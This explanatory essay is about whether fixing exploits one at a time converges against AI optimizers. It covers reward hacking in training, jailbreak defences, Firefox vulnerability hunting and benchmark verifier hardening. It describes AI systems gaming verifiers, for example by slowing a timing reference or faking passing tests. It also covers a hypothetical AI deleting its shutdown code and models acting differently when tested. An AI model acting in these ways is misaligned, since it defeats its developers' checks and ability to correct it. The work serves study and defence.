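# When closing exploits one by one succeeds against an optimizer

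## Why closing one loophole can lead to the next

Iterative patching means repairing a system one flaw at a time. Somebody finds a way around a rule or safeguard, the people in charge close it, and the search starts again. Legislators fix tax law this way, and software companies fix security holes this way. AI developers now do the same with the scoring programs that train their models and the safeguards that stop those models from helping with dangerous requests. Sometimes the flaws run out, but often each repair only moves the problem somewhere else. Nobody can tell which is happening by counting the flaws fixed.

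When a government bans a drug by name, producers can sell a slightly different molecule with much the same effect. The European Union's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), describes producers as following a "reactive replacement strategy", switching their starting chemicals to evade legal controls. Euronews (2026) reported that fifty drugs new to Europe turned up in 2025, about one a week, and that the agency now monitors more than 1,000. Wider bans have not clearly ended the process. China controlled ten nitazenes, a family of strong synthetic opioids, and the agency's analysts warned in EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness* that the market might turn to new derivatives or to other families. China then banned all nitazenes in July 2025, and Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe* mentions the same possible shift. It is unclear how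 far the bans cause such shifts, because one rival family, the orphines, had already appeared in Europe in 2024, before the blanket ban.

The producer in this example is an *optimizer*, meaning anything that searches for the option that scores highest on a given measure. Legislators want dangerous drugs off the market, but police and courts apply a list of banned substances. That list is a *proxy*, a measure used in place of the goal. A dangerous molecule missing from the list is an *exploit* because it passes the test without being what the test's designers intended. Adding it to the list is a *patch*.

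AI training has the same parts. Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its coding model Composer by reinforcement learning. The model acts, a program turns the result into a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward behavior more common. To open a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a machine-readable request called a tool call. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they at first threw out every training example with an invalid tool call. Composer therefore received no penalty for a broken call, and it learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team patched this by counting broken calls as failures.

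Jackson and colleagues also found a subtler exploit. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so training pushed it to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Composer made edits less often until the team changed the reward function. Jackson and colleagues do not present this second exploit as an effect of the first patch. However, both exploits let the model avoid being scored on a hard task, and closing the first did not prevent the second.

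### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave the general argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. Suppose an AI ranks its options by some criterion and option X comes first. The programmers dislike X, so they add a penalty meant to cover X and everything like it. The AI then takes the best option that the penalty misses. The options most similar to X probably share whatever made it score well, so the new choice is probably a close variant of X that the penalty just fails to cover. Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* restates the argument and adds that the replacement may be just as dangerous as the original.

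Yudkowsky's example is an AI told to produce human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its programmers make it more capable, and it can now also plan to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI administers heroin.

Penalizing heroin alone is not enough. Suppose heroin scores 90, cocaine 88 and taking out the garbage 5. A penalty that lowers heroin to −10 leaves cocaine on top. The penalty works as written, but it doesn't change the order of the other options. This can happen even if the AI has no special preference for drugs.

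In the story, the programmers next penalize cocaine and the other prohibited drugs, so the AI starts researching a drug that is on no list. When they penalize the AI for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, it plans to use a separate machine to administer heroin. They extend the penalty to machines, and it plans to pay humans to do the job. When they penalize involuntary drugging by anyone, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalize that too, and the AI goes back to the garbage. All seems well until the AI becomes capable enough that nobody can edit it against its will, and it gains the option of altering human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

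In symbols, the criterion in round $i$ is $U_i$, and the best attainable option under it is $X_i$, which the humans find undesirable. They add a penalty $P_i$, so that

$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i,$$

and the AI settles on some option $X_i^*$ that looks acceptable. Then the set of options grows. The best option under $U_{i+1}$ is now $X_{i+1}$, which differs from $X_i$ by about as little as it takes to escape $P_i$. The quiet stretch at $X_i^*$ matters to anyone who has to judge a patching campaign. Good behavior right after a patch is what one would see if the patch had solved the problem, and also what one would see if it had not and the optimizer had yet to reach the next exploit.

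An optimizer's behavior also reveals little about exploits other than those that earn the most reward. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a study of automated testing for the ice hockey video game NHL26, trained a playing agent 20 times from different random starting points. Every run ended with one of the same two shots, a snapshot from the left of the goal or a backhand from the right. The runs could show only which two weak spots earned the most reward, so a tester who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the game had no others.

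The next exploit may also be very different from the last. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects firsthand accounts of *reward hacking*, the usual name for exploits that arise in training. In one account, agents fighting battles in the strategy game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some enemies have shields that grow back, so the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and struck them again instead of finishing the enemies off. After the researchers patched this, the agents found a way to break the simulator itself. Closing one exploit can lead to another, whether or not the two are similar, if the best remaining option is one that nobody wanted.

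### Patch-resistant problems

A companion entry, *Patch resistant*, uses the term for problems that tend to reappear somewhere else after a simple fix. The term is a warning against naive solutions, and the entry states that such a problem may still be solvable. It traces the resistance to two sources.

One reason is that some strategies help with almost any goal. Avoiding shutdown is one of them, since an AI can usually achieve more of whatever it pursues if nobody switches it off. In the entry's example, a self-modifying AI deletes its shutdown code. When the programmers penalize deletion, it writes a function that restarts it after the shutdown. When they penalize continued operation, it builds a second agent to carry on the work while it is technically off. Each patch blocks one way around the shutdown but leaves the AI with the same incentive to find another.

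The other source is that human values are complicated. An AI that maximizes smiling proposes to pin people's lips into a smile. If its designers redirect it to the brain states behind smiles, it proposes giving people heroin. If they then ban artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that make people's bodies produce the drugs themselves. A short rule captures only a few of the many independent things people care about, and the option that scores highest under the rule is likely to be bad for the rest.

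Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments under the Arbital entry. He did not expect reasonable people to build a system that maximizes something and then try to rule out its bad solutions one by one, because that plan looks doomed from the outset. He thought the argument counted against that family of designs but left open whether other designs share the problem. Yudkowsky suspected that capable systems would end up maximizing something over a rich set of options, whatever their designers intended. The Composer episode partly supports Yudkowsky, since its developer trained on an explicit score and corrected that score one exploit at a time.

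Both sides agree that the argument holds only under certain conditions. The first is that the optimizer has a wide range of options. A programmer who wants to forbid the center square in tic-tac-toe can check every other square to confirm that none is a substitute for the center, but nobody can check every chemical that way.

Closing one loophole leads to the next only if the optimizer's search is strong enough to find those that remain, and the search can grow stronger while the patching goes on. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) found that repairing flawed scoring programs before training misses whole classes of flaws, which surface only as the model improves.

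The last assumption is that a patch removes options without changing the goal that favored them. Designers of chess programs don't need an endless series of patches to define good play, because the goal is right to begin with. Human players cannot always identify the best move, but a program can be given an exact definition of a won game.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the argument directly. They built 72 simulated rule systems, many based on real regulations with their historical amendments removed, and trained a language model to propose plans that scored well under the rules. After each round they turned every successful exploit into a written patch, and any later plan that violated a patch received no reward. They continued for 100 rounds in five of the environments. The highest scores mostly came early, but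 new loopholes kept accumulating to the end, and some later plans kept the old mechanism while matching the wording of the patches. In an artificial rule system with planted loopholes, discovery leveled off much sooner, which fits the assumption about rich option spaces. Raising the penalties in the scoring rules up to 20-fold delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

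The patches in this experiment were weak. Many addressed an exploit's visible wording without removing its mechanism, and both the simulator and the judge were language models. The result is good evidence that such patches can keep failing for a long time, but much weaker evidence about patches that remove the mechanism.

### Three kinds of optimizer

The argument applies to anything that searches, but the evidence comes from optimizers that differ greatly in what they can do and in what a defender can see.

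A training process searches by trial and error for behavior that earns a high score from a *verifier*, the program that decides whether a task was done. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 computer tasks and found 323, or 16%, in which a model could earn full marks without doing the work. One task asked for a working virtual display at three resolutions. The models found three independent ways to fake it, and blocking any one of them would have left the other two. Training with such a verifier rewards the same shortcuts. Developers do have one large advantage in training, because every attempt takes place on their own machines, where they can record it and stop the run.

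Outside attackers are people, or programs that people run, trying to get a finished model to do something its developer has forbidden. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *Red-teaming* is attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, often for money. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which the AI company Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on the vast majority of harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions in a row, so a trick that unlocks one answer gives little help. The defense consisted of *safety classifiers*, separate models that read the main model's inputs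 or outputs, or in some designs its internal activations, and block what they classify as harmful.

The usual measure of such a defense is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that succeed. This rate depends on the threshold for success and on the attacker, so it means little unless both are reported. The red-teaming in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later study of the same type of defense, set the threshold at half the score that an unguarded model earns for its answer. After Zhong and colleagues had repaired the verifiers of 77 command-line tasks, the same model succeeded in 39% of attempts when they gave it descriptions of known exploits and in 17% when it had to find its own.

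The remaining kind of optimizer is a deployed model that pursues its own ends, the case Yudkowsky had in mind. Here the model being patched is also the one searching for exploits, and it may know about both the patch and the test. Some models can already tell tests from real use and behave differently in each, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an international scientific assessment. A training process does not hold exploits back, and a red-teamer paid by results has good reason to report them, but a model that recognizes a test could leave an exploit unused until the test is over. With such a model, finding no new exploits after a patch is weaker evidence that none remain.

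### Cases in which patching ended

In some cases, however, the sequence of exploits stopped. When the verifier from *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, was used as a training reward, an agent learned to write output that confused the language model acting as judge. Adding one general check on the style of the output ended both the exploit and further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, repairs made during training cut reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06% across 20 controlled experiments. The model also got better at the real work, solving 46.7% of unseen tasks at least once in eight tries, up from 21.7%.

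If the argument is right, at least one of its assumptions did not hold in the cases where patching worked. Perhaps the optimizer could reach only a few exploits and closing them opened no new ones, which would be enough to explain the result. The repair may have changed what the verifier rewarded, so that a whole class of exploits lost its value at once. Or the search may have been too weak or too short to find the remaining exploits, in which case the success would last only until a stronger optimizer came along.

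## Defining convergence and checking whether it is guaranteed

A patching campaign has *converged* when further rounds of attack and patching find nothing that matters. That can come about in three ways, and each needs different evidence:

- *Exhaustion*: no exploit is left.
- *Outranking*: some exploits are left, but the intended behavior scores higher than every one of them.
- *Unaffordability*: exploits that would pay off are left, but finding the next one costs more than the optimizer can spend.

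Exhaustion is the strongest claim, because it holds against optimizers of any capability and with any goal. It is also the hardest to establish, since the failure of one attack doesn't rule out others that would succeed. When Zhong and colleagues hardened KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics chips, *held-out attacks* (used only to test the result, not to guide the patches) stopped working altogether while the attacker inside the patching process was still finding new exploits.

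Suppose the intended solution to a task scores 80, and five exploits score 100, 95, 90, 70 and 60. An optimizer that takes the best option it can find starts with the exploit worth 100. Patching that one moves it to 95, and the next patch moves it to 90. After the third patch, the best option left is the intended solution. The exploits worth 70 and 60 still work, but the intended solution outranks them, so three patches are enough.

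This kind of success depends on how well the optimizer searches. If a stronger model finds a sixth exploit worth 85, cheating again scores higher than honest work, even though the system hasn't changed. Success also depends on the honest score. A patch that makes the verifier reject some good solutions might lower the honest score from 80 to 65, and then the old exploit worth 70 would score higher. The pass rate for honest attempts did fall, from 76% to 65%, after Zhong and colleagues repaired the verifiers of their command-line tasks. A model that gets better at the task might instead raise its honest score to 88, which would make the exploit worth 85 harmless without any patch.

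The relevant score is the one the optimizer can expect from honest work, which varies by task. If a model solves a hard task only half the time, honest work scores 40 on average, and the exploits that score 60 and 70 both beat it. Composer's broken tool calls on hard tasks fit this pattern. Anyone checking for outranking should therefore look at the hardest tasks separately.

Closing exploits can make the intended behavior the optimizer's best remaining option only if the optimizer gains something from that behavior. Training meets this condition, because the verifier rewards honest solutions too. A person who wants instructions for a weapon gains nothing from a refusal, so they prefer any exploit that works. Against such attackers, a defender can hope only to close every exploit or to make the remaining ones require more resources than the attacker has. If a deployed model has its own goals,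 developers may not know whether it would prefer the intended behavior to the exploits available to it.

### The finite case

Under strict conditions, patching is guaranteed to eliminate every exploit. Suppose a system has $N$ exploits, and every patch removes at least one, adds none and leaves legitimate behavior unchanged. The number of exploits then falls by at least one with each patch, so none remain after at most $N$ patches, regardless of the order in which the exploits are found.

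If a patch can fail to close the exploit it targets, as some did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, some rounds may make no progress. If patches can add exploits, the number of exploits may stay level or rise. The count doesn't depend on the condition about legitimate behavior, but the guarantee would be worthless without it, since a patch that blocks everything removes all $N$ exploits at once.

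The argument also assumes that every round begins with somebody finding an exploit. If the search finds none while some remain, patching stops too early. So the counting shows that patching must stop, but it does not show that every exploit is gone unless the search always finds one when any remain.

A finite set can also be too large for the proof to be useful in practice. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) can receive about $10^{470}$ different 100-token prompts. The proof covers all of them, but no campaign could work through them one at a time.

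Mozilla argues that its Firefox browser falls under the finite case. *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found 271 vulnerabilities that were fixed in Firefox 150. An older Anthropic model had led to 22 fixes two releases earlier. According to Mozilla, the newer model can find every category of vulnerability that humans can, and it has found none that an elite human researcher would have missed. People designed the browser in modules so that others could reason about it, and Mozilla concludes that its defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. It cautions that code may outgrow human understanding as AI writes more of it.

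People have kept finding vulnerabilities in Firefox since then. Willison (2026), a software developer, charts between 17 and 31 Firefox security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Firefox 159, released in late October, fixed another 167. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) warns against comparing that figure with earlier releases, because Mozilla now files separate records for memory bugs it used to bundle together. In November, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

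None of this refutes the claim that the defects are finite. Each new model may be finding more of one large stock of old defects, or new code may keep adding new ones. The age of the bugs would help to tell which. Daniel Stenberg of curl, a program for transferring data, proposes this measure in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026). He argues that if the tools are as good as people hope, a project should soon be fixing only bugs it introduced very recently. The Firefox bugs that Willison mentions include one that was 15 years old and one that was 20, so old defects still remained in the spring. Vulnerabilities were also still turning up in curl. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced 22 security fixes for the October release.

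### Patches that create new exploits

Suppose now that each patch removes one exploit but creates $r$ new ones on average. Fixing the original $N$ exploits creates $rN$ more, fixing those creates $r^2N$, and so on. If $r$ is below 1, the expected total number of patches is

$$N + rN + r^2N + \dots = \frac{N}{1-r}.$$

The table below gives the totals for a system that starts with 40 exploits. The last column assumes that the number of new exploits per patch follows a Poisson distribution.

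| New exploits per patch ($r$) | Expected patches in total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 550 |

Near $r = 1$, the total number of patches becomes very hard to predict. A team that estimates $r$ at 0.9 when it is really 0.95 will expect half as many patches as it needs. Luck also matters more. With $r$ at exactly 0.9, one team might finish after 250 patches and an equally careful one after 600.

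At $r = 1$, each patch introduces as many exploits as it removes, on average. A campaign may still end by chance, but its expected length is infinite. When $r > 1$, the number of exploits tends to grow. Starting with 40 exploits and $r = 1.1$, the chance that patching ever finishes is about 1 in 2,300 under the same random model.

Only exploits that would not exist without the patch count toward $r$. An exploit found after a patch may have existed before it, so $r$ is easy to overestimate. In the example with scores, the exploit worth 95 appeared only after the one worth 100 was gone, but the patch did not create it. To estimate $r$, a team can try each new exploit on the system as it was before the patch.

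The formula also assumes that a patch removes exactly one exploit. If a patch removes $c$ exploits on average, the number remaining falls by $c - r$ per patch, and the campaign needs roughly $N/(c-r)$ patches, as long as there are still groups of exploits that large to remove. With $c = 4$ and $r = 1.5$, 40 exploits take about 16 patches, even though each patch creates more than one new exploit.

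### Learning the rule from mistakes

A campaign can finish much faster if each failure rules out many wrong versions of the safeguard. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied a learner that answers yes or no to each case in a series and finds out after each answer whether it was right. For a safeguard, the cases might be requests, and the question is whether to block them.

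The learner starts with a list $H$ of candidate rules, one of which is correct. The *halving algorithm* applies every rule on the list to the new case and gives the answer that most of them produce. Once the right answer is known, it strikes off every rule that got the case wrong. If the learner made a mistake, then at least half of the rules were wrong, so at least half of the list goes. The correct rule always stays. A list of $|H|$ rules can therefore lead to at most

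$$\log_2 |H|$$

mistakes. With 1,024 candidate rules the learner makes no more than 10 mistakes, and with a million no more than 19.

This holds even if an adversary picks the cases and their order. But Littlestone points out that the bound doesn't limit how late the mistakes can come, because the adversary can repeat a familiar case for as long as it likes before moving to a new one. In one of his examples, each possible rule singles out one input. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are about a billion inputs and as many rules. The learner makes at most one mistake, since the first miss identifies the correct rule, but nearly a billion different cases may pass before it happens.

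The guarantee requires the correct rule to be on the list. A longer list is more likely to contain it but also allows more mistakes. If the list includes every possible way to sort those billion inputs into yes and no, $\log_2 |H|$ is about a billion, which allows one mistake for every input. The learner then has no advantage over somebody who patches each case separately.

It also requires feedback after every case. If an outsider finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret, the defender gets no feedback, so the safeguard can fail many times on the same kind of request without the list getting any shorter.

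### Counterexamples on demand

*Counterexample-guided synthesis*, a method for writing programs automatically, runs a loop much like a patching campaign. In the system described in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006), a programmer writes a program with gaps in it and a separate specification of what it should do. One solver fills the gaps so that the program is right on every input collected so far. A second solver looks for an input on which the program still violates the specification. Such an input, called a *counterexample*, is added to the collection, and the first solver fills the gaps again. When the second solver proves that no counterexample exists, the program is correct.

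*Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains that the loop must end if there are finitely many candidate programs, because every round excludes at least one. Solar-Lezama and colleagues bound the number of rounds by counting inputs. An input of $m$ bits has $2^m$ possible values, and in the worst case each one turns up as a counterexample. In their experiments, the loop needed far fewer rounds. It took 59 to complete a program that reverses a 64-bit word and so has about 18 quintillion possible inputs. The number of rounds grew with the number of unknown bits in the program's gaps, not with the number of possible inputs.

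The loop may take a long time to end even when it is guaranteed to end. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) proves that even the finite problem is NP-hard for a large class of these methods, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

According to Jha and Seshia's *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), the loop may or may not reach the right program if there are infinitely many candidates. In their example, the task is to identify a rectangle on a grid of whole numbers, and the method finds the right one after finitely many counterexamples even though there are infinitely many rectangles.

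It can also fail in a way that resembles the nearest unblocked strategy. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, give an example with a single adjustable number, $\theta$, which has to be at least as large as every number from 0 to 1. The right setting is 1. Each repair raises $\theta$ just enough to cover the counterexamples found so far. Suppose the search returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, and continues in the same pattern:

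$$x_k = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{k+2}.$$

Each of these is a genuine violation, and each repair fixes the one it targets, but $\theta$ never gets past 1/2. If the search had returned the worst violation instead, it would have returned 1 first, and one repair would have been enough.

Boetius and colleagues prove that repair ends for several simple models, including linear regression, if the search always returns the worst violation. In those cases the worst violation can always be found at one of the finitely many corners of the allowed region. They also show that repair can go on forever for neural networks with an unlimited range of inputs. For neural networks with a limited range, the usual case in practice, they could neither prove nor disprove that it ends. One difficulty is that the worst input can lie anywhere in the range and may move when a repair changes the network.

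Repair can succeed even without a guarantee of convergence. In the reported experiments, searches that stopped at the first violation caused no practical problems and often finished sooner than searches for the worst violation.

### Why language and program behavior rarely qualify

The halving algorithm and counterexample-guided synthesis both need one of the candidates to be correct. There may be no correct candidate for a safety classifier that reads only the text of a request, because the same question about a toxic chemical can come from a factory's safety officer or from a poisoner. If the right response depends on who is asking, every rule based on the text alone will be wrong in some cases, no matter how often it is patched.

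Verifiers can have the same problem. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which a model must destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result, so the designers would have to change the test environment before any check inside it could detect whether the model overwrote the file.

Synthesis also needs a way to find a counterexample whenever one exists. The second solver can do this because it has an exact specification and because the programs take inputs of limited size and always stop within a limited number of steps. For programs without such limits, Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether a program will behave as intended. Nobody has an exact specification of "harmful" for natural language, so a solver would have nothing to check against.

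Red-teamers and attacking models are what Boetius and colleagues call falsifiers, meaning they can find violations but cannot prove that there are none. In an experiment on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the researchers repaired the network with a fast falsifier until it found nothing more, then ran a complete search. The complete search often found further violations, and the network needed several more repairs. Jailbreak campaigns have no complete search to run after the red-teamers stop.

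Synthesis also has the advantage that each new candidate must satisfy every counterexample collected so far. Retraining a language model to resist a new jailbreak doesn't guarantee that it will still resist the old ones. A team can partly compensate by keeping every exploit it has found and rerunning them all after each patch.

### Aiming for unaffordable search

Because exhaustion is hard to prove and outranking does not apply to attackers, most safeguards aim to make the next exploit too expensive. Mozilla says the software industry had long regarded zero exploits as unrealistic. Mozilla aimed to make attacks on Firefox so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford one, and so valuable that even those attackers would hesitate to use it casually.

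In the simplest model, each attempt costs an amount $a$ and succeeds with probability $p$, so the expected cost of a success is $a/p$. If an attempt costs \$2 and one in 5,000 succeeds, the expected cost is \$10,000. An attacker with only \$1,000 can make 500 attempts, which gives about a 10% chance of success. If ten such attackers try independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. When a single success is enough to do the damage, the defender has to consider the combined budget of everyone who might try. A long run of failed attempts can put a statistical upper limit on $p$, but only for attackers like the ones who made those attempts.

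The price of searching for exploits can also fall quickly. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, an openly available language model, could attack recent versions of Firefox. The model succeeded on six versions released between mid-September and late October 2026. It took 12 to 48 hours to build the attack tools, and individual trials cost about \$1,000 in computing.

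The model located the weak spots by reading published changes to Firefox's source code, including repairs that many users had not yet installed, so the test did not measure the cost of finding a flaw from scratch. Publishing a patch can therefore make an exploit cheaper to find while some users are still running the old version. Even so, many people can afford \$1,000, and a defender who had relied on the cost of expert labor would have to recalculate the price of an attack.

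## Running the loop of attack, patch and validation

Scoring programs for AI agents are well suited to studying iterative patching because a team can attack, repair and retest them automatically. Zhong and colleagues built such a loop after auditing 1,968 command-line tasks and finding exploits in 323. The three models in the audit could not read the verifier's source code. A language model then judged the 4,848 passing runs and classified 75% as cheating. The researchers checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

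The true number is probably higher, because a task that resisted these three models may still have flaws. The total of 1,968 also counts 108 tasks twice, judging by the overlaps between collections that *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), gives 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used collection of 89 tasks, the count rose from 13 to 47. According to *every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, people had already spent an average of three hours reviewing each of those tasks, and the benchmark's developers had used an AI agent to try to cheat on every one.

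### The hacker, the fixer and the solver

The loop has three roles, usually played by three separate AI agents. The *hacker* tries to earn full marks without doing the task. The *fixer* studies a successful exploit and edits the verifier to block it. The *solver* then attempts the task honestly under the edited verifier. If the solver passes, the edit stays. Otherwise, the loop discards the edit, and the fixer tries again with a log of what went wrong.

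Before the first attack, the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task. Tasks it cannot solve are dropped, because its later failures on them would not be evidence about the patches. This check cut one set of 100 tasks to 77.

The hacker has three attempts per round and can read summaries of its earlier failures in that round. If all three attempts fail, the loop labels the task "robust" and stops. It also stops after ten rounds of attack, or when the fixer decides three rounds in a row that the supposed exploit was an honest solution.

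The label is weak evidence. Suppose an exploit remains that the hacker would find in one attempt out of five. If the attempts are independent, the hacker will miss that exploit three times in a row about half the time.

### Helping a weak hacker find more

Zhong and colleagues used a fairly weak model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, as both hacker and fixer. They then tested the repaired verifiers against two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Using weaker models to prepare a verifier for stronger ones is called *weak-to-strong hardening*. It matters because a verifier may later face models stronger than any its designers could test against.

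To make up for the hacker's weakness, the researchers let it read the verifier's source code. One verifier in KernelBench, the set of programming tasks for graphics chips, scored a program by dividing a reference program's running time by the submitted program's. A hacker with the source raised its score by slowing down the reference, which produced a reported speedup of almost 94,000 times. Hackers with the source found this exploit twice. An attacker could find it without the source, but none did in 49 attempts.

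The hacker loses this access for the last two of the ten rounds, so it makes its final attacks knowing only what an ordinary test-taker would know.

The other aid is a shared pool of repairs. When a fixer writes a patch that could help with other tasks, it adds the patch to the pool. The other tasks' loops then skip an attack and let their fixers install the patch. A loop can't skip two attacks in a row, because otherwise it could keep importing repairs without ever testing its own task's verifier.

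### Two case studies

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 100 KernelBench tasks and measured the result on one of them, a matrix multiplication. They collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn them into 133 attacks. They also collected 49 attacks from each of the two stronger models without hints, and a similar number of honest solutions. An attack succeeded if the verifier accepted its output as correct and reported a speedup of at least 12 times.

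They ran the loop on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks and tested all of them. On each task, Gemini 3.1 Pro made one attempt with each of eight exploit strategies that human researchers had described, three attempts without hints, and three honest attempts.

| Share of attempts that passed | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal-Bench before | Terminal-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
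| Attacks without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Attacks without hints, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Honest attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% (after a correction) | 76% | 65% |

The Terminal-Bench averages understate how exposed each task remained. In a combined analysis of several runs, 92% of the repaired tasks were still vulnerable to at least one of the eight known exploits. A model in training needs only one working exploit, so a patch that stops two of the eight may provide little protection.

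The zeros for KernelBench are also limited, because the test did not cover attackers that learn from feedback. The researchers generated the attacks once and scored the same submissions against each version of the verifier. They argue that fresh attacks would have been no different, because the attackers could not see the verifier and received no feedback. But a model in training receives feedback as reward and could adapt to each patch.

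### Why KernelBench was easier

Every task in this part of KernelBench uses the same verifier, which compares the program's output with a reference and measures the running time. Only the computation differs from task to task. An exploit of the timer therefore works on all 100 tasks, and so does a patch for it. The pool accumulated 171 changes from 45 tasks. Fifteen of them remain in the final verifier for the matrix task, all from 13 other tasks.

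Sharing was only part of the reason for the result. In a run without the pool, the matrix task's own loop cut known exploits to 2% and Gemini's attacks without hints to 0%. If one loop alone could stop nearly everything the outside attackers tried, they could probably find only a few exploits.

Terminal-Bench tasks range from configuring servers to debugging statistical models, and each has its own tests. Bercovich and colleagues observe that the exploits in the audit are specific to individual tasks, not to the software that runs them all, which makes them harder to patch. The most common kind, present in 2,243 of the 3,632 cheating runs, was a program that passed the tests without doing real work. To stop it, a fixer has to work out what the task requires and write a test for it. The pool can't supply such a test because it holds only repairs to code the tasks share.

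Variety explains only part of the gap. All eight known exploits used on Terminal-Bench tamper with software that the verifier relies on, and the same trick can work on many tasks. These exploits were possible because the agent and the verifier ran in the same container, a self-contained software environment, so the agent's changes were still in place when the verifier started.

Zeng and colleagues moved the verifier into a separate container before patching began, and copied across only the files the agent was supposed to produce. They tested 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with a newer attacker, Claude Opus 5, and gave it the same eight exploits. The move alone cut the attacker's success rate from 95% to 18%, and running the loop afterwards cut it to 5%. Running the loop without the move left the rate at 82%. The tasks and models differ from those in the earlier study, but much of the 39% that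 remained there probably came from the verifier sharing a container with the agent, a design flaw that the loop's patches had left in place.

### False signs of convergence

The clearest false all-clear came from a version of the KernelBench loop with no source access and no pool. It stopped at round 2 with the label "robust" after the weak hacker had failed three times. Known exploits still worked for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 52% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than the hacker, succeeded in 44% of attempts with known exploits and 61% without hints, the same rates as before any patching. A team should therefore test the result with attackers that played no part in the loop, preferably from more than one developer.

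Success rates can also rise again. In the full KernelBench run, known exploits worked in 17% of Gemini's attempts at round 2, 41% at round 5 and none at round 8. Its success rate without hints went from 2% to 61% and then to zero. Against the same round 5 verifier, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded without hints only 2% of the time, so a team that tested with Opus alone would have missed most of the problem.

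This rebound occurred because the figures come from copies of the verifier in which the researchers had loosened two checks that blocked honest solutions. With those checks left in place, the attack success rates at round 5 were only 5% and 0%, but no honest solutions passed. Most of the verifier's apparent strength at round 5 therefore came from checks that made it unusable. By round 8, the other defenses were strong enough without them. Attack and honest success rates are informative only when a team measures both on the same version of the verifier.

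After round 8, the hacker inside the loop was still finding exploits, but the success rate of the held-out attacks could not go any lower, so it could no longer measure whether further patches helped.

Whether those remaining exploits matter depends on what an attacker can see. Zeng and colleagues repaired 53 KernelBench tasks and then attacked them with three strong models. The models succeeded in at most 2% of attempts when they could not read the verifier's source, but broke between 75% and 91% of the tasks when they could. The patches made exploits very hard to find without access to the source, but did not remove them all.

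A result that depends on attackers not seeing the verifier is fragile. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that one company's submission included the test files for every task, which the company said was an accident. Anyone who relies on this secrecy should also measure what happens when attackers can see the verifier.

Some patches made tasks easier to exploit. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on Terminal-Bench with the shared pool but without source access. Excluding honest solutions, known exploits worked 51% of the time on the repaired tasks, compared with 43% on the originals. The researchers think the hacker never attempted attacks of this kind, so no fixer defended against them, while patches for other exploits added code that these attacks could use. Running a held-out test on both the original and the repaired system will catch this problem.

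### Patches that reject honest work

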